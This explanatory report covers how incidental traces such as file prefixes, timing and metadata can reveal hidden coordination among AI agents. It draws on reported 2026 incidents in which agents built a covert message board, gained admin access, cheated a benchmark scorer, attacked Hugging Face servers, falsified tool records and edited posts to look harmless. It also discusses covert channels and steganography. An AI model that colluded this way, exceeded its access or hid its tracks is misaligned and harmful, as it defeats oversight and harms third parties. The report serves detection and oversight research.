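# Incidental traces as evidence of hidden coordination among AI agents

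## What counts as an incidental trace, and what would it be evidence of?

An incidental trace is an observable by-product of an AI agent's activity that was not made to inform the agent's overseer, meaning the people and automated systems responsible for noticing and stopping unwanted agent behaviour. Examples include a timestamp, an odd file name or a burst of downloads at an unusual hour. Such traces matter most when several agents work together without permission, because the agents have no reason to report what they are doing and may have some reason to conceal it, so the overseer has to rely on what the activity left behind. In July 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*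 (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation group.

### Agents, scaffolds and transcripts

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions towards a task with little human input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a loop in which new input enters the model's context, the model chooses a strategy and calls a tool (such as a shell command or web request), the result goes back into the context, and the cycle starts again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a schedule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together. Likewise, a habit in the traces that looks like the agent's own may come from either the model or the scaffold.

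A transcript is the stored record of the reasoning, tool calls and tool results from one agent run. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Engineers also call a transcript a "trace", but the word means something different in forensics. The scaffold writes a transcript on purpose, whereas a forensic trace can be anywhere, including in systems that nobody set up to watch agents.

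Developers often run many agents at once, repeating the same task because model outputs vary and testing many tasks side by side. Each run may have its own sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, while all the sandboxes draw on the same package repository or cache. OpenAI's agents shared one such repository, and METR found that they noticed each other's downloads in it before they began to communicate. Shared resources can also link runs whose agents never communicate. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make separate runs fail together, and reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

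### Four kinds of trace

Forensic scientists have worked with by-products for much longer than AI developers have, and they start from the principle, credited to Edmond Locard, that every contact leaves a trace. *A Framework for Harmonizing Forensic Science Practices and Digital/Multimedia Evidence* (2018), from the US forensic standards organisation OSAC, defines a trace as "any modification, subsequently observable, resulting from an event". This definition includes absences. If a tool call appears in a system log but not in the transcript, the gap is a trace, and Gruber and Hilgert list it as a possible sign of tampering. The Sydney Declaration of 2021, quoted in *Science serving justice*, calls traces "the remnants of past activities" and cautions that investigators assess them in context and always with some uncertainty.

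It helps to sort AI agents' incidental traces by where the resemblance or oddity lies. One kind is the reused identifier, a name, prefix or tag that recurs across runs or systems. Agents that write to other agents often give themselves handles, and one of OpenAI's agents based its handle, PHASEONE10841, on the name of its task. If the same handle turns up in a second system's logs, the overseer has evidence linking the two systems, but it may be weak, because two agents with the same task could choose similar handles.

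Timing is another source of incidental traces. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied a social platform for AI agents, where agents built on the open-source assistant OpenClaw wake on a "heartbeat", typically every four hours or more. An agent that follows its heartbeat posts at fairly regular intervals. This rhythm comes from the scaffold, so thousands of agents can share it without interacting. Irregular intervals are harder to interpret. An agent may wake off schedule because another user mentioned it, because it is retrying a failed request, or because its owner's laptop shut down, as *Autoreflection* (2026) notes. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents on the same platform as irregular, though their median intervals of under four minutes still pointed to automation.

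Quirks of style or scaffold can be strong evidence of which agent did a piece of work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five AI coding agents, and 97% of those from GitHub Copilot opened with a commit labelled "Initial plan". A classifier that saw only the accompanying text, with every name, link and signature removed, still identified the agent with a weighted F1 of 0.947 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, and 1 is perfect). Restoring the names and signatures raised it only to 0.973. The classifier did much worse on Claude Code, the rarest of the five agents, with an F1 of 0.446 on the stripped text. Even a correct match identifies only the product, and two unconnected Copilot runs will usually both begin with "Initial plan".

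The remaining kind of trace is metadata and resource use. Gruber and Hilgert ran OpenClaw through a series of actions, saved an image of the disk after each one, and compared successive images to see what had changed. They recovered timestamps, session identifiers, logs of scheduled tasks, old configuration backups and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An agent that uses many tokens on a trivial task leaves such a trace even if its final answer looks ordinary. How long this material lasts depends on how the scaffold cleans up its files. OpenClaw's clean-up routine removes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, but "deleting" a session only renames its transcript and leaves the text on the disk.

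### What is not an incidental trace

An agent produces the content of a message deliberately, so the content is not an incidental trace, even when the agent never wanted the overseer to read it. But the same object can carry both content and traces. OpenAI's agents posted messages by creating directories in the repository's cache. The words in a directory's name are content. The time of its creation is a trace, and so is the presence in a package cache of directories that no package needs. An overseer would still have these traces even if it could not decode any of the words.

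Deliberate marks fall outside the definition because someone put them there to inform. They include watermarks (patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that others can recognise it), registered agent IDs, and signature lines such as "Generated with Claude Code". They are convenient, but Ghaleb observes that anyone who wants to hide can strip a signature line in one step. Mixing marks with traces also spoils the measurement. In the dataset behind the pull-request study, Claude Code's contributions could be identified only by their signature, so a classifier that used the signature would only have reproduced the label.

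### One odd prefix, four explanations

In an invented case, two agents are working on unrelated jobs in separate sandboxes. Both save their working files under names that begin with "qv7_", though neither job calls for that prefix. The overseer notices the match and wonders whether the agents are communicating.

The two agents might be cooperating openly. A coordinating agent, acting within its permissions, may have told both to use the prefix so that it could collect their files later, with the instruction visible in all three transcripts. The match would then be evidence of harmless contact.

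The shared prefix could also be a convention that arose without contact. Both agents run on the same model, and the scaffold gave both a prompt containing a sample file called "qv7_draft". This is an example of a common cause, meaning a shared model, prompt, scaffold or schedule that makes agents look alike although nothing passed between them. A subtler version involves what game theorists call a focal point, a choice that each party makes because it expects the other to find it obvious too. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) discusses focal points as a way for agents to settle on a code without first exchanging a message. An odd prefix looks like a poor focal point to a human, but two copies of the same model may both find it obvious.

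Coordination can also be tacit, meaning that agents adapt to what they see each other do without exchanging messages. For example, one agent might list a shared folder, notice that a clean-up script never touches another agent's "qv7_" files, and copy the prefix to protect its own. In a real case, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing, even though the algorithms had no explicit communication channel.

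The last possibility is secret communication. The agents use the prefix as a signal, with "qv7_" meaning "this task is impossible" and "qv8_" meaning "I have found a way round". The file names are then a covert channel, a means of passing information through something not designed or permitted for communication. If the agents also choose names that any reader would take for ordinary working files, they are practising steganography, which is hiding a message inside innocent-looking content so that nobody notices it. A covert channel does not always involve steganography. The directories in OpenAI's package cache were a covert channel, but many of the messages were in abbreviated English that a person who looked could largely follow.

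Writers disagree about how much of this to call collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the term whenever autonomous agents cooperate in an undesired manner. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secrecy and a benefit at others' expense, but allows the coordination to be tacit. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) require communication followed by harmful action, and say that agents that do not communicate are only coordinating or cooperating. However, they count watching another agent's past actions as indirect communication, so the agent that copied the prefix from a shared folder might meet their communication requirement.

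Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. This definition suits an overseer best because a broken rule is easier to establish than a shared motive. Hidden coordination is collusion in which two or more agents adjust their actions to one another in a way that the overseer has not permitted and is not shown. Tacit coordination and secret communication can both qualify, but a prefix that both agents took from the same prompt does not.

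Two quantities describe how well a trace separates these cases. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a trace is if the agents coordinated than if they did not. If "qv7_" appears in a prompt that both agents received, the match is about equally probable whether or not they coordinated, so the ratio is close to one.

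### What an overseer may want to prove

The overseer first needs to know that the trace is genuine, which OSAC treats as a separate forensic question called authentication. The next steps are to establish that contact occurred, who took part, what they agreed, and whether they meant to hide it, each of which is harder to establish than the one before.

Contact means that information passed from one agent to another by some route. In the prefix case, a log entry showing that one agent listed the other's folder shortly before it first used "qv7_" would nearly establish contact. The overseer can sometimes establish contact without being able to identify the agents involved. Rose and colleagues note that a test can show that some group colluded without showing which one. The number of possible groups grows very fast, since *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. Ten agents can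 form 1,013 groups, and twenty can form over a million.

Identifying the participants requires evidence that ties a trace to a particular run. Style usually shows only which product left the trace. Handles are less specific than they look, because agents choose their own and another agent can use the same one. Transcripts and session identifiers are better evidence where they survive, because the scaffold assigns each one to a single run.

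Establishing what the agents agreed is even harder, since a trace may show that a signal passed but not what it meant. The overseer can try to infer the agreement from later behaviour, but then has to show that the communication made the difference. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would define collusion to require that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication. In practice they drop this condition, because a monitor cannot always rerun events with a message removed, and rely on correlation instead. Even when a rerun is possible, it may be weak evidence. Gruber and Hilgert stress that identical inputs need not produce identical traces in an agent, so a single replay that turns out differently could be due to chance.

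Whether the agents meant to hide anything is a separate question. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, had proposed common prices to rival agents and later remarked in its reasoning that "my pricing coordination worked". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which recounts the episode, expresses doubt that one can ascribe intent in the traditional sense to such a system. The proposal and its apparent success were both visible, but they do not settle whether the agent wanted to hide either.

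Gruber and Hilgert regard recorded reasoning as the closest available approximation to an agent's intent, but note that several model providers release only summaries of it. Motwani and colleagues show that if collusion helps agents reach their goal and they are penalized only when caught, secret collusion scores higher than either honest work or open collusion, and training towards that score could produce it without any intent to deceive. It is easier to test whether the agents took steps that had no use except to keep the overseer from seeing. Renaming the "qv7_" files just before each audit would be such a step, but leaving the prefix out of a progress report would not, because an agent might omit it for no reason.

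## What did traces reveal when OpenAI's agents coordinated in 2026?

The agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board left a very full record of what they did. Investigators later recovered a great deal from these traces, but the traces did little to stop the coordination while it was happening. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, the same day METR published its independent investigation. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, had already published its own accounts.

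### From a note in a cache to an attack on Hugging Face

The agents' shared package repository was Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted so that they could install software without direct internet access. On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory that named the file and ended "upload if found!" OpenAI treats this as the first post on what became a message board. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a vulnerability because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credentials.

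One agent's incidental trace can lead others to start communicating. When OpenAI later reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had written notes into shared infrastructure only to aid memory or test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there, and sometimes began collaborating in the same place.

By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the public internet for them, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to it. Their heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a break-in, and took the system offline. They started a new instance on 6 July. OpenAI told METR that the replacement erased every message on the old board, although OpenAI's report adds that responders preserved the old system's storage.

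OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. They included tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software vulnerability to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they tended to look for a way to cheat, and Artifactory was one of the few systems they could reach.

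The two reports give different times for the start of the new board. OpenAI's table of events lists the first message in the form of a directory at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR reports that the main board was founded at about 23:00. These times may be compatible, because METR also reports that the main board's founder, PHASEONE10841, discovered it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to send a message. It would therefore have made its first test directory at about 16:00, and OpenAI may have counted that test as a message. METR also describes an earlier, less popular board on which agents left messages by requesting web pages with made-up names.

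Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, and by the end of 13 July the number of agents had risen to roughly 1,200. Many of the messages were about how to fool the program that scored ExploitGym. The agents wrongly believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had captured the flag by the wrong route. It would have accepted a flag that they had already worked out by another method.

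The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find material about ExploitGym. On the morning of 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet (two according to METR, 14 according to OpenAI) and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return their own internal files, and at 16:07 UTC agents ran their first command on those servers. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

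OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about a different break-in, and responders connected the two the next day.

### Directory names, handles and reply tags

Each message on the main board was the name of a directory in one of Artifactory's caches. The first was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help from an agent that had made no progress with its assigned bug. Nearly every later message also began with "zz". METR attributes this to the agents' standard tool for reading the cache, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order and so put these names at the top. The agent that posted the first message, PHASEONE10841, may have taken the idea from a repository in the cache that happened to be called "zzhacked".

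The prefix made the investigators' work much easier. OpenAI's copy of the cache held about 20 million files and directories, about 1.2 million of which had names beginning with "zz". Most of these were fragments of files, which agents had to split up because directory names have a length limit. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. METR and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

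The agents chose "zz" so that other agents would see their messages, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade humans. Agents that wanted to avoid human attention would have had good reason to choose names that looked like package names, so an overseer should not expect their names to be as easy to notice.

Agents' handles indicated their assignments. The handle PHASEONE10841 combined parts of the target program's name, PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, and the bug's number, ARV010841. Ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and called itself PHASEONE with a different ending so that others could tell the two apart. Three more agents went by 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. METR believes the number identifies a task they shared.

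Handles also confused METR at first. It took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was a name. It was also unsure whether each handle belonged to one agent throughout, until a fuller set of transcripts showed that it usually did, although agents sometimes confused one another.

Reply tags linked messages into conversations. When an agent signing as V8REG asked another for details of its research, it ended the request with "REPLY_zzANSWER_V8REG" to show the recipient how to begin its answer. An investigator can use such tags to match questions with answers without understanding either. METR counted 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent, using a strict rule that probably missed many more. Some messages also seem to include the time of writing. One that METR dates to 21:13 UTC contains the tag "OS2113".

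METR's impression was that over 90% of the cache entries without the prefix came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, for example by trying to reach web addresses connected with the tests, and that fewer than 5% came from legitimate use of Artifactory. The 90% figure is approximate because it comes from a sample that an AI model selected. Someone looking at the cache would have seen that agents were misusing it, even without decoding any messages. But this misuse would have been weak evidence of coordination, because an agent cheating on its own leaves the same kind of entry.

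### Tracing messages back to agents

METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of particular vulnerabilities. To see how much this set covered, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

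For the third visit, OpenAI searched for a single string, "github-remote-cache/zz", the cache folder's name followed by the agents' prefix. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. With the earlier set, METR had about 1,300 transcripts.

Searching for the path probably worked better because an agent that used the board would normally have the path somewhere in its transcript, whatever it was working on. An agent that only gave advice or tested an idea might never mention Hugging Face. The choice of keyword cannot be the whole explanation, since the earlier list of indicators already included the path. The method also requires investigators to know where the board is, as they did here.

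METR then drew another 100 messages and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. Six more appeared to come from agents in the set, but the action itself was missing, often because the transcript ended early or because a reset of the agent's container (its enclosed working environment) had erased part of the record. METR could not trace the remaining message. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the surviving transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of only 100, the true share written by these agents could still be as low as about 95%, even if 99 of the messages are correctly attributed to them. And because every message in the sample came from the board, the test could not detect agents that communicated only by other routes.

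The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them. It looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time 14:00 and then, 20 messages later, 14:10, METR would assign 14:02:30 to the fifth message after the first reading.

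To check the method, METR removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 estimates, the median error was 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours. This test somewhat understates the method's error, because clock readings tend to cluster and an action far from any reading is harder to date. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were all within a few minutes.

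This precision is enough to show how the attack spread over a morning, but it may not show who acted first in a fast exchange. In one case an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. About one estimate in ten would be off by more than a minute, which could make a timely veto look late. METR's reconstruction also dated one apparent act of tampering to before the board existed, and METR thinks the date or the classification is wrong.

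Tracing who wrote and who read each message also helped METR work out what the messages meant. Many were too compressed to understand alone, but the agents' reasoning just before writing or after reading them supplied the context. This changed METR's picture of the incident a good deal. After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. It needed the larger set to follow the big joint projects from start to finish and to discover that some agents had falsified their own tool records.

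### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the coordination several times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and noticed agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, after the outage, responders found evidence that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights.

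Staff who saw the traces in June understood that agents were exchanging messages, but they did not treat this as a reason to intervene, and the information did not reach the people who might have intervened. OpenAI states that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also emphasises how early the first sighting came.

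The automated alarms reacted to what the agents did to the infrastructure, not to their messages. The alert on 27 June concerned network probing, and the one on 19 July concerned unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions, made through Artifactory's accounts. The outage may be a partial exception, since messages contributed to the traffic, but responders investigated it as a service failure and then as a break-in. No agent alerted a human, though METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six that considered it.

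OpenAI learned of its part in the attack by exchanging evidence with Hugging Face, the victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at the outside service. The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the open internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The matching hostname and account made a coincidence much less likely.

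OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought. It says its current system would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning, but the June responders had also received an alert and understood the activity it flagged. It may therefore matter just as much that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

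### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. It uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise in its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several of these signals exposed the attack. The company announced the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. At that point it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the system ran on.

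Before the announcement, Hugging Face had used AI agents to analyze the attackers' action log, and it reported that they did in hours what would usually take days. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

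A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. According to the extract quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the attackers had left on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the count for each day:

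| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access, cleaning up |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, which was also the day with the most messages on the board, according to METR. This agreement is reassuring because the two reconstructions started from different records.

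The reconstructions differ on how many agents took part. Hugging Face's timeline attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent" running on a combination of OpenAI models. METR, which had access to the board and the transcripts, counted about 700 agents with their own handles, specialities and coordinators. The log recorded commands, which look much the same whether one agent planned the whole sequence or hundreds divided it between them.

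They also differ on the motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, but METR concluded that most of the agents wanted information about how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. An agent with either motive would have searched the same datasets, so the commands alone could hardly have shown Hugging Face which motive an agent had.

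### Contact between runs at the UK AI Security Institute

A smaller incident in the same month also involved contact between agents that were supposed to be working separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents against simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

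The contact took place on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. One agent left messages there offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes the episode as separate agents forming "a swarm", and reports that Mythos created 145 GitHub repositories in one run. AISI's own description suggests something looser, in which later agents used what one agent had left, with no clear sign that they replied.

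A reused account is good evidence of contact because an agent cannot log in to an account that another agent created without obtaining the login details, whereas two copies of a model might well invent similar file names independently. Reuse does not show that the agents had a joint plan, since the later ones may only have found a useful account.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. As at OpenAI, the contact itself had not raised the alarm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes the discovery to general monitoring, and AISI accepts that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 using automated scanning and expert reading.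 Human experts can manage 122 runs, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

Because the agents worked on a public site, outsiders could see what they left. A project maintainer spotted and rejected malicious code from one agent, and a member of the public who was suspicious of another piece of code opened it in an isolated environment. But AISI did not control the site, so it had to work with GitHub to remove the material and notify the users the agents had approached. By then, one agent had already edited some of its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

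### Gaps in the record

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what METR actually examined. METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe on 6 July, so the account of how the agents first began exchanging messages depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

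OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR had collected over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to quote only 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that the redactions removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

The agents also communicated outside the main board. Some wrote messages in a second cache, in the "property" fields attached to cached files, or in the names of web pages that did not exist. Others shared files through outside services, including Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory during the period. METR did not check this estimate carefully but found it consistent with what it saw. The estimate warrants some caution because METR's search of the transcripts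 for other channels missed the property fields, which it found while searching for agents trying to delete messages.

Agents may have altered some of the evidence before anyone collected it. By 19 July they had gained enough access to Artifactory to edit or delete what was on the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month. It considers serious alteration unlikely, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

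METR's heavy reliance on AI analysts is harder to correct for. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

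GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident it would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, though such a model can still make ordinary mistakes. METR believes a careful human researcher would have avoided most of the errors it found. But it judges that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long.

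## How strong is the evidence when two agents share a trace?

METR could work out who had contacted whom because it had the agents' transcripts and knew where they posted. An overseer often starts with much less, perhaps two agents that chose the same odd file name or stopped work in the same minute. How suspicious the overseer should be depends on how common coordination was to begin with, and on how much more often coordinating agents produce such a match than innocent ones do. Bayes' rule combines the two:

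posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of coordination before the overseer sees the match, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If 1% of pairs coordinate, the prior odds are 1 to 99. If a match is 50 times more probable when a pair is coordinating than when it isn't, the posterior odds are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The match is strong evidence, but the pair is still more likely to be innocent.

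### Counting pairs

A match involves two agents, so the number of pairs that could produce a false alarm grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). If ten of the agents collude with one another, they form 45 colluding pairs, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair is colluding are about 1 to 11,100.

Suppose the overseer has a test that flags pairs of agents that use the same unusual file prefix. It catches 90% of guilty pairs and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. But it flags about 40 guilty pairs and 500 innocent ones, so only 7.5% of its flags are right.

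A second test with the same error rates can rescue the result, but only if it goes wrong for different reasons. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. The formula was written for AI models judging factual claims, but it holds for any two yes-or-no tests. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 agents and counts only the pairs that every test flags. It assumes that the two tests miss guilty pairs independently.

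| Tests used | Guilty pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix test alone | 40.5 | 499.5 | 7.5% |
| Plus a second test, errors independent | 36.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Plus a second test, ρ = 0.01 | 36.5 | 5.5 | 87% |
| Plus a second test, ρ = 0.26 | 36.5 | 130 | 22% |
| Plus a second test, identical false alarms | 36.5 | 499.5 | 6.8% |

The last row shows what happens when both tests respond to the same common cause. Suppose one prompt contained a sample file with the prefix and a sample folder layout, and the second test checks for matching folder layouts. The second test will then flag every innocent pair that the first test flagged, so it rules out none of them, and it misses four guilty pairs that the first test caught.

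Even a slight correlation makes shared false positives much more common. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, independent errors would coincide one time in a million, so the second term of the formula dominates almost as soon as ρ rises above zero. The table's value of 0.26 is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families, using probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) to judge true and false claims. Within a family it was 0.36. The difference hardly mattered in their experiments because the error rates were much higher: both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. A detector that has to search half a million pairs works at far lower error rates, where the correlation matters much more.

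If overseers use AI models as their tests, the results will probably be somewhat correlated. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provides only about as much independent information as two votes. For agents estimating a quantity, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates that *m* estimates with correlation ρ are worth *m* ÷ (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, nine estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

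False flags can also cluster. If a prompt given to only 32 of the 1,000 agents led them all to use the same prefix, those 32 innocent agents alone would produce 496 matching pairs. On a chart of matches, they would look like a conspiracy three times the size of the real one.

Raising the prior odds may be easier than finding an independent test. If access logs show that only 50 of the 1,000 agents could reach a shared folder, and the ten colluders are among them, there are only 1,225 pairs to check. The prefix test would then flag about 40 guilty pairs and one innocent pair, so roughly 97% of its flags would be right. This works only if the logs cover every route, because the search would miss a colluder who used another one.

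### How often copies of one model match by themselves

The example takes the false positive rate as given. For agents built on the same model, that rate can be hard to know, because a trace that looks very improbable to a person may be the answer the model gives most often.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in 50 independent conversations. The model produced the same 16-character string 18 times, and only 30 different passwords in all. Standard calculators rate the strength of such a password at about 100 bits, which would make a repeat practically impossible.

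For a match like this, the likelihood ratio is at most one divided by the trace's frequency among innocent agents. An agent that copies the popular password from another agent will certainly have it, but an agent that has had no contact with the other will still have it 36% of the time. The ratio is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. An overseer who trusted the calculators would have estimated it at around 10³⁰.

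Agents may leave this kind of trace in ordinary work. Irregular found that coding agents setting up a database sometimes invent a password without telling the developer, although they could run a secure generator with one command. If two matching passwords came from a secure generator, the match would be overwhelming evidence of contact, so the overseer should check the transcripts to see where each password came from. Irregular's finding also slightly weakens the evidence from a reused account, since a copy of the same model might have picked the same username and password.

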